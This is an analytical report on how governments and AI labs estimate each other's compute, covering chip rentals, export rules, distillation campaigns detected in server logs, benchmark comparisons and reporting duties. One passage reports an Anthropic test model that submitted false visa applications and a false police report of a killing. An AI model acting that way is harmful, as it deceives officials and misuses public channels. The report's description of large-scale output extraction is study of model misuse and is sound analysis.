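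Whistleblowers could alert the government sooner, at least in the United States. California's SB 53 protects AI company employees in some cases when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. A federal whistleblower bill from May 2025 would extend such protection, and two bills from 2026 would require companies to tell the government about certain risks or incidents involving models they use only internally. None of these measures covers an employee who only thinks a training run is larger than the public knows. A Chinese employee who gave the same information to a foreign government would risk prosecution for espionage. Washington therefore learns much more from whistleblowers about American labs than about Chinese ones.

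### Why rented chips are hard to see

Suppose Nvidia legally ships 10,000 H100s to a data center in Malaysia, and a Chinese developer later rents them for 90 days. Customs officers record one import, before the developer is involved. The developer sends its data and code over the internet and gets back a trained model, so no chips cross a border to reach it. At 35% utilization, the chips could perform 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in those 90 days, more than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

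The Standard reports that Nvidia will require certain foreign cloud providers to use its location-tracking technology, which can help catch smugglers. Tracking wouldn't help much with rented chips, because it would only show that the hardware was still in Malaysia. The useful evidence is in contracts, payments, account records and network traffic, most of which belongs to the data center. If the customer is a shell company or a reseller, even the operator may not know who is using the chips.

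Estimates of remote access's share of China's AI compute differ. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, relaying Nikkei Asia, cites an IFP projection that remote access could account for a quarter of that compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's central estimates imply that the share already exceeded a third at the end of 2025.

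### The Commerce Department's review and new rule

For years, cloud companies had good reason to think renting chips to Chinese customers was legal. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider doesn't send the customer any hardware, software or technology. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule didn't expressly mention renting.

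*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS, the agency that enforces the chip controls, was reviewing how Chinese AI companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad. Attention to the issue had grown after the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July. BIS was still working out how this market operated nearly four years after the first controls.

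The rule that followed in November should produce some of the missing records. Exporters now have to keep records of the customer checks they get from foreign data centers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centers that already provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies must get a license by February 17, 2027, or face future export restrictions. Each application will disclose a rental that BIS may not have known about.

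An operator that applies for a license could be giving BIS evidence against itself, though, because BIS now maintains that some earlier rentals were already illegal and wants violators to report themselves. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this includes exports on behalf of a Chinese company that uses more than half of a data center's compute. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Some operators will probably drop their Chinese customers quietly, and BIS may never learn what those customers did with the chips.

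The threshold of about 750 H100s is low enough to cover any single-site rental that could support a frontier training run, since that many chips would have needed almost five years to train Meta's 405B model. But it applies separately to each data center or group of linked data centers, so a developer could still rent 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected sites and use them for experiments or inference. The rule also exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. A company that used exempt chips for training would break the rule but might go unnoticed.

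Other parties also collect information. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Nvidia has indicated that it won't sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report relayed in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. To apply that policy, Nvidia has to know who rents chips from its customers, so its files may be more complete than the US government's.

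### The Remote Access Security Act

It is unclear whether BIS has the legal authority for all of its new rule. The agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law to regulate cloud services. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let BIS require licenses for remote access to controlled technology and penalize violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

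The Senate had not passed the chip bill by mid-November. In early December, several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip bills to the annual defense act. If a court struck down the November rule before Congress acted, BIS could lose much of its new power to demand customer information.

### What China can learn about American labs

Chinese analysts can learn a good deal about American computing capacity from public sources. These include the company disclosures and state filing that Epoch used in its analysis of Abilene, as well as Epoch's estimates. How Chinese agencies use this material isn't publicly known.

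Open records contain much less about training methods, but a company can learn about them by hiring an American lab's former researcher. Such hiring is often legal if the researcher doesn't bring confidential information. Beijing can also demand help under China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Outsiders can't tell how often Beijing uses that power to learn about foreign labs.

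The theft of documents from Google is better established. In January 2026 a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Feith told Congress that Ding took more than 2,000 confidential pages about the company's AI work while secretly setting up a business in China. The Justice Department says the material covered Google's chip systems and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Such documents could help a rival build a better cluster or estimate Google's utilization, but they wouldn't necessarily reveal the compute used for any particular model.

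The verdict also doesn't establish that the Chinese government ordered the theft or received the documents, because American law doesn't require prosecutors to prove either in an economic espionage case. They have to show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or someone acting for it.

A more recent allegation remains unproven. In October 2026, the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had determined that a former Megaspeed executive close to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was passing information to Beijing. A spy with access to Nvidia's order book could learn about chip purchases by many American labs. Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that its secrets were compromised, and China denied trying to ensnare Huang. Head Topics reports that US officials disagreed about the strength of the evidence, and that the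 attorney general said on November 12 that his department had not reached a conclusion. AP could not confirm the reports, and the intelligence is not public.

### Deception

Counterintelligence, the work of finding and defeating foreign spies, gives both sides a reason to distrust what they collect. If Chinese officers discover an American source inside a lab, they can arrest the source or control what the source sees, who may then unknowingly pass on false figures. A long record of accurate reports doesn't rule this out, because officers can let through true but unimportant information to make a later lie more believable.

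IFP proposes that US agencies and AI companies similarly mislead foreign industrial spies, including AI agents that steal information. A false training budget might cause a Chinese lab to waste money. It could also leak to the press, enter public estimates and mislead American officials who didn't know about the operation.

It can be hard to guess whether a planted number would be too high or too low. A Chinese developer with smuggled chips would want its compute to look small. But Beijing might want Huawei's output to look large, to persuade Washington that export controls are useless. An American lab might exaggerate its compute to discourage competitors, or understate it to avoid regulation.

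The best defense against a false claim is to compare it with evidence that is hard to fake. If a source says that a Chinese site has 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the site should need about 103 MW of IT power, as one building at Abilene does. A site with a 20 MW power supply couldn't run them all. If the site has enough power, the claim is possible but unproven, because a careful deceiver would choose a number that fits what satellite images can show.

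## What AI labs learn from their own logs and from rivals' released models

A developer that wants to train on a competitor's outputs has to request them, and the competitor logs the requests. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can therefore see a small part of some rivals' training in their own customer traffic. Like anyone else, they can also study the models that rivals release.

### Recognizing training in customer traffic

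A single request usually doesn't show whether someone is collecting training examples. An accountant might also ask a model to analyze sales data step by step. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company looks for tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at a few skills that are valuable for training. Accounts that share a payment method or send requests at the same times are probably coordinated.

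To work out who is behind the accounts, Anthropic compares network addresses and the technical details attached to each request with what it knows about a rival's staff and systems. It also asks other companies whether they have seen the same users. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so Chinese users go through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed data collection with unrelated customers' requests. A lab could therefore blame a rival for some of those customers' traffic, or overlook the rival among them.

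### The 2026 disclosures

In a February 12 letter to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. In a passage quoted by Just Security, OpenAI said these employees wrote code to collect outputs for distillation. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said other Chinese developers and university labs were using its models in ways that would help them build competing ones.

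CNAS (2026) notes that Google reported similar activity but did not explicitly identify anyone. Toner went further than Google, telling the Senate that Chinese firms were behind the activity all three companies reported.

Anthropic has published the most numbers. On February 23 it named three developers, and by October it had named seven, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

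| Developer | Period | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | June to July | Over 3.4 million |

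Anthropic expresses "high confidence" in its February attributions. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched details of the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it relied on technical traces and timing that fit the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This shift is consistent with data collection, but many ordinary customers also switch quickly to a better model. The links to named employees would be stronger evidence if outsiders could check them.

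Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its logs, so outsiders can't use them to check the labs' claims. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), for example, reports that OpenAI announced on September 30 that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, with a core group it tied to individuals linked to Moonshot, but no published records confirm this. Labs have good reasons to keep their logs secret, since the logs contain customers' data and would reveal how detection works, but secrecy also hides any errors.

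The US government has backed the companies' claims. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI jointly issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Anthropic's list has Xiaomi and SenseTime instead of StepFun. If the agencies relied on the companies' logs, the advisory adds little independent evidence.

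Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, IBTimes UK reports, but outsiders can't check the denial. NVIDIA, which offers Moonshot's Kimi K3 model to its customers, lists the size and sources of the training data as undisclosed. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. DeepSeek had not confirmed a separate press report, based on anonymous sources, that it and Moonshot trained their latest models heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

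All of these companies have something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with cheap Chinese models. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on Chinese labs' access to chips, and argues that people who don't know about distillation mistake Chinese progress for proof that the controls have failed. But CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic says it gave up significant revenue by blocking distillers, and if that is true, it probably believes its own findings. Moonshot reportedly plans to list its shares in Hong Kong, so it has a reason to present its models as its own work. Fudan University (2026), giving a Chinese view of the White House's position on distillation, says Washington wants to keep access to AI, and the competition around it, aligned with American interests.

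### From requests to a rival's model

The totals in the table are not counts of training examples, because Anthropic's logs record what Claude wrote but not what the customer did with it. A rival could train on the answers, discard most of them, or use them only to test its own model. Some of the reported use clearly had other purposes. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and that Alibaba also used it to develop training infrastructure. Moonshot allegedly forwarded about 300,000 of its own customers' questions to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's.

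They can still give a rough idea of scale. The security agencies refer to "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests about 1,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, Alibaba collected about 150 billion tokens in three months, or 0.4% of the 36 trillion it used to train Qwen3-8B. But a small amount of the right data can have a large effect. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1 into another model, as described above. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have yielded about three times that amount, and the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek would have yielded about 4% of it.

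These amounts include only the use that Anthropic detected. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, which analyzes the February claims, describes the likely impact on the three developers as "very mixed" and notes that nobody knows how much other use went untracked.

Timing can also be misleading evidence that distillation gave a model its skills. Anthropic says that Z.ai distilled cybersecurity skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3, which US government testers later rated the most cyber-capable open model released so far. But its predecessor, GLM-5.2, already held that position in June 2026. Z.ai may have used distillation for GLM-5.2 too, or it may simply be good at training models in cybersecurity.

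The direct way to measure distillation's contribution would be to train the same model with and without the borrowed outputs and compare the results. Only the rival can do that, which helps explain why well-informed people disagree. Toner said in April that public information doesn't show how much distillation contributes, and that it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. The security agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of those developers' strategy. The agencies may have secret evidence, but both statements could be true, because a company can make distillation central to its strategy and still get most of its model's ability from its own training.

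### Is distillation worth seven months?

IFP puts the US lead over China in AI capabilities at about eight months, and says countering distillation could add roughly seven more. It attributes the seven-month figure to "a US industry estimate" and doesn't explain the method. American labs would benefit if the government acted on that estimate.

One check is to compare the result with past gaps. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Adding the estimated seven months gained from distillation to today's eight-month gap would give 15 months, longer than any gap Epoch has measured. Epoch's period includes almost two years before the known distillation campaigns, which the US agencies date to "at least late 2024". For the estimate to be right, Chinese labs without distillation would have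 to be further behind now than they were then. That could be true if chip controls have hurt them more over time, or if they were already distilling unnoticed in 2023, but it's a demanding assumption.

The estimate can also be expressed in compute. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so seven months of growth is

5^(7/12) ≈ 2.6

Methods also improve during those months, so distillation would have to reduce the compute a developer needs by a factor of more than 2.6 to be worth seven months. Epoch thinks distillation can make up for a several-fold compute shortage, but probably not a tenfold one. A seven-month gain is therefore possible, but only if distillation works well across most of what a model does.

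Kimi K3 provides weaker evidence in the other direction. Moonshot released it in July 2026, when Anthropic's count of Moonshot's requests was far above the February figure. Some observers believe Moonshot distilled it partly from Anthropic's Fable. If distillation gave a large and growing benefit, the model should have scored above the trend for Chinese models, but thezvi reports in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's capabilities index was exactly on that trend. However, if earlier Chinese models were also distilled, the trend already includes some of the benefit.

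IFP also double-counts part of the effect of distillation if chip controls keep Chinese models small. It adds the seven months to the several months it expects from tighter chip controls, and suggests that the lead could reach more than two years in the best case. But IFP argues that a smaller model learns less from a large American one, so controls that keep Chinese models small already remove part of the benefit of distillation.

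Anthropic's new safeguards could provide a better test of whether distillation is worth seven months. The company said in October that the safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning extracted from Claude by 90 to 99%. It can count only the extraction it detects, and anonymous sources say the Chinese labs moved on to OpenAI. But if other American developers achieved similar reductions and distillation is worth seven months, the gap should widen noticeably in the following year or so. The November chip rule could also widen the gap, which would complicate the comparison. Until there is such a test, seven months is best treated as a high guess.

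### What a released model reveals

When a developer releases open weights, it lets anyone download the model's parameters. Outsiders can then inspect its design without relying on the company's word. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's documentation, shows that most layers contain 896 blocks of parameters called experts, of which the model selects 16 for each token. From the listed dimensions, each expert should have about 33 million parameters:

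- all experts: 896 × 33 million × 92 layers ≈ 2.7 trillion parameters
- selected experts: 16 × 33 million × 92 layers ≈ 49 billion parameters

The first result is close to the reported total of 2.8 trillion, which suggests the calculation is sound. The second is a minimum for the active parameters, because every token also passes through shared parts of the model. An analyst would still need the number of training tokens to calculate the training compute.

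The format of the weights is also easy to misread. Moonshot released Kimi K3 with 4-bit parameters, but according to NVIDIA, Moonshot trained with that format from the start of supervised fine-tuning, an early step of post-training. The released file therefore doesn't show the precision of the arithmetic used in pre-training, which analysts need to know to choose the right peak speed for the chips.

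Technical reports can supply missing figures such as tokens and chip-hours, but the developer decides what to include. Academic papers sometimes reveal more. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* reviewed dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and found evidence, independent of American server logs, of how Chinese organizations approach distillation. This evidence shows that the practice exists, but not how much it contributed to any particular frontier model.

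A model's prices can give conflicting clues to its size. DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs 2.3 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini for new input, 23% less for output and 81% less for input stored from an earlier request. An analyst could conclude that V4 Pro is larger or smaller depending on which price they used. Open weights help because outsiders can run the model on known chips and measure its speed and cost directly, which they can't do with a closed model.

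Models sometimes identify themselves as another company's product, but this is weak evidence of distillation. A model has no built-in record of who trained it and produces whatever name seems likely from its training data. The web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT and Claude, so a developer can pick up such answers without querying either model. A model can also inherit them from another open model. And if Moonshot did forward customers' questions to Claude, an answer from "Kimi" that claimed to come from Claude could have been accurate. Self-identification is more informative if it comes from a model run from downloaded weights, happens consistently and appears alongside other unusual traits of one particular model. Even then, IBTimes UK notes, similar outputs alone don't establish that one company trained on another's responses.

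### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has evaluated several Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. CAISI (2025) called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Kimi scored 40.0% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, against 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the two were nearly equal at 89.3% and 89.8%. CAISI called Kimi only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, though it scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, against DeepSeek's 36.7%.

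The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 was more ambitious. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields, including two that are not public, so DeepSeek was less likely to have trained on the questions. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
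| PortBench (programming, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

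CAISI weighted the five fields equally and scored ability on a scale where every 200 additional points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times V4 Pro's. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

According to DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro matches models that are only about two months old. CAISI probably ran the fairer test, because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain the difference between their estimates. Still, the choice of benchmarks changed the estimated lag by six months, almost as much as distillation is supposed to shorten it.

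V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on the public programming test and by 34 on the private one. This result fits the claim in an April 2026 White House memorandum that distilled models appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks but don't replicate their full performance. The result could also occur if the developer had tuned its model to public tests without distilling anything, or if the private test is simply harder. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that the memorandum's claim no longer holds consistently and cites the hacking abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

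CAISI's chart also shows the US lead growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, shows a fairly constant gap, and suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the chip controls, which look more successful if the gap is wide. CAISI's weighting also affects the size of the gap. One hacking benchmark makes up a fifth of the total, as much as three mathematics benchmarks together, and V4 Pro nearly matched the best American model on those three.

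For Kimi K3, CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and tested only hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 could not fully take control of the target software in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models finished it in six and seven of ten. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

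The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' capabilities rather than what ordinary customers can get from them. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. An adversary might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

These results support a US lead of several months in released models, with a larger lead in hacking than in mathematics. The published estimates are not fully independent. Just Security's average of seven months matches Epoch's and probably comes from it, and IFP's eight months matches CAISI's. The blog thezvi put Kimi K3 at least four months behind, with six months as the best guess.

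scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that "months behind" can also mean two different things. CAISI's figure measures how long ago American models first reached V4 Pro's level. It doesn't predict how long DeepSeek will need to reach today's American level, which could take more or less than eight months depending on its chips and methods. IFP doesn't say which kind of lead it expects to grow by seven months.

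## Estimating deployment and the use of compute outside the main training run

Tests of a released model show what its developer finished some months ago, but little about how many users the developer can serve or how much research it is doing for its next model. To estimate these, analysts work out how much compute the developer can use and how it divides that compute among final training runs, experiments and customers.

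### How a developer divides its compute

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-documented example. Epoch AI started from documents that OpenAI had shown investors and journalists later saw, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research. OpenAI spreads its research costs over "multiple years" in its accounts, so its actual research spending in 2024 was higher. Epoch assumed the costs were spread over two years and doubled the $1 billion to $2 billion. Outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, so Epoch combined the two into $5 billion for research and development. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections.

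Epoch then estimated the cost of each of OpenAI's final training runs. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it multiplied cluster size by duration and by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The estimate ranges from $130 million, with every input at the low end of its range, to $1.2 billion, with every input at the high end. Even the high estimate is only about a quarter of the $5 billion spent on research compute, so the conclusion that most of that compute went elsewhere is much safer than Epoch's central figure of 9.6%.

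The shares that Denain and Wu calculated for OpenAI and two Chinese developers imply that research budgets were four to ten times the cost of the final runs:

| Company | Research compute | Final runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | $480 million | 10 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | $27 million | 8 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | $32 million | 4 |

Including the $1.8 billion for serving users, OpenAI's whole compute bill was about 14 times the cost of its final runs.

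The Chinese ratios depend partly on chip utilization during reinforcement learning, which Denain and Wu put at 5 to 20% in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix. At the lower range, the same reinforcement learning would cost roughly three times as much, so final runs would take a larger share of the budget for any model that used a lot of it.

Analysts who track only final training runs can also misjudge whether a lab's compute use is growing. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI's spending on research compute grew by about 60%, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $8 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch had earlier cited a projection of $9 billion for 2025.

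### From power, spending and contracts to chips

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five American developers could use at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned the chips. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the method, which differs for each developer because each discloses different information.

For OpenAI, Epoch starts from the company's own figure of 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier, divides the power among those chip types, and converts the result to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Epoch thinks there is a 90% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts refers to computing equipment alone. If it includes cooling, the total could be little more than a million.

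Epoch checks this against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $16.3 billion in 2025. The formula is

H100-equivalents = annual spending rate ÷ (price per H100-hour × 8,760 hours)

The spending rate has to be the one at the end of the year because the fleet grew quickly. For OpenAI, this method gives 1.64 million, close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

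Anthropic didn't disclose its capacity, so Epoch uses an OpenAI memo that put it at 1.4 gigawatts. About half of that was probably Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than Nvidia's newest ones. At an average of 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, Anthropic would have had the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s.

The spending figures don't fit well with the memo's figures, which put Anthropic's power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI. If both companies had paid the same per chip and grown at the same pace, Anthropic would have had only about 730,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. Data centers offer some support for the higher figure. Epoch estimates that Amazon's Indiana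 campus, which reportedly serves Anthropic, had 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that a Mississippi site that may also serve it had another 200,000. Anthropic also rented other chips from Amazon and Google.

For Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, Epoch starts with the parent company's chips. It subtracts those that were probably not yet installed and estimates the lab's share of the rest:

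- DeepMind: 4.98 million × 69% installed × 46% share ≈ 1.58 million
- Meta Superintelligence Labs: 2.31 million × 74% installed × 52% share ≈ 0.89 million, plus about 0.09 million rented

The weakest part of Epoch's estimates is the share of each company's compute that goes to its AI lab. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI compute went to its cloud business, but some of that runs DeepMind's own models for business customers. Epoch thinks DeepMind's share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. It calls its estimate of the Meta lab's share "pretty rough", since Meta also needs chips to recommend posts and advertisements.

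Meta's contracts show why analysts can't count signed deals as compute. In late 2025, Meta agreed to rent capacity worth roughly $7 billion to $8 billion a year, including $2.3 billion a year from CoreWeave. But CoreWeave's accounts for early 2026 list only two customers above 10% of its revenue, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, so Meta must have been paying it at most $800 million a year, about a third of the contracted rate.

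Epoch is most confident about SpaceXAI because its parent company described the chips in filings for a stock listing.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figure |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A competitor's memo |
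| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company filings |

These ranges can't establish whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute. The figures also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, even after its parent company rented a data center to Anthropic. The table has no Chinese developers, and Epoch's *AI Chip Users* (2026) attributes the choice of companies largely to its researchers' greater familiarity with the American industry.

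OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users in 2025, which comes to roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents based on its compute at the end of the year. To estimate deployment from that, an analyst has to guess what the chips were running. At two operations per active parameter, a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters needs 200 billion operations to generate a token. Running that model at 10% utilization and 16-bit speed, the chips could generate about 430 million tokens a second. That figure would halve at 5% utilization and double at 20%.

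### Sales through cloud partners

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell businesses access to their models through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, but they record these sales differently. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Anthropic's models, Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue, pays for the compute and gives the cloud company a share. For the same sale before 2026, OpenAI booked only $20, and Microsoft paid for the compute. An analyst who estimated serving compute from revenue would get five times as much for Anthropic's sale as for OpenAI's.

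Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so its estimate for Anthropic includes the chips behind these sales, while its estimate for OpenAI probably leaves them out. Epoch AI thinks this choice could change the estimates by 10 to 25%.

The lower figure comes from Anthropic, which reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of sales. If that was 20 to 40% of what customers paid, the sales came to between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion, out of total revenue of $4.5 billion. Epoch uses roughly $1 billion. Since most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training, Epoch concludes that serving these customers used about 10% of the company's compute. For OpenAI, it estimates that Microsoft's machines could add as much as about 25%.

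Treating both companies the same way changes the comparison:

- as published, OpenAI had 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic
- without the partner sales, it had 1.6 times as much
- with them, it had up to 1.8 times as much

The published figures thus make Anthropic look closer to OpenAI than either consistent count does. A forecast of OpenAI's next training run should leave out Microsoft's machines, because OpenAI can't use them for research, but an estimate of how widely OpenAI's models are used should include them. Estimating that use has become harder because OpenAI stopped receiving a share of Microsoft's sales in April 2026, so its revenue no longer reflects those sales.

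### Models used only inside a company

An unreleased model has no price, and outsiders can't test it or time its answers. The chips running it look like any others in the data center. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that these internal models were about two months ahead of public ones as of early 2026. It notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. Companies use the time before release to make a model safer and cheaper to run, but their staff can already use it for AI research.

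Developers sometimes reveal the delay between training and release in a system card, the document about a model's tests and risks that they publish with the model. OpenAI disclosed in GPT-4's system card, published in March 2023, that training had finished in August 2022. Such disclosures help date past training runs, but they don't help find a model that is still secret.

Leaks come sooner but are less reliable. AFPI cites reports that Anthropic finished training a successor to its Mythos 5 model in late June 2026. Such a report can date a training run, but it doesn't give the model's size or how much compute was used.

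Accidents can expose internal models too. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted one visa application in May 2026 and 19 in August through a public web form, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. RMF24's Polish report, *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, adds that a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false report of a killing and that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. These reports show that Anthropic had connected a test model to the internet by May and took about four months to discover that month's application. They don't show how many copies of the model were running.

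### What developers have to report

The US government once required AI developers to disclose more. In January 2024, developers were about to start giving it their safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The underlying order also covered very large training runs and the location of large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it a year later.

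The current federal arrangements are mostly voluntary. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before they share them with other trusted partners. That month the government was reportedly still asking Meta to submit its models for review (Moon, 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*). The White House finalized the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

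After the Anthropic incidents, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, called reporting such events a national security duty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But UA.News and RMF24 note that the statement specifies no penalties.

In September, six companies also signed a White House accord on internal controls and audits. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The published milestones cover model behavior, not how much compute the models use.

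State law is more specific about internal models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to give the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so false visa applications might not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

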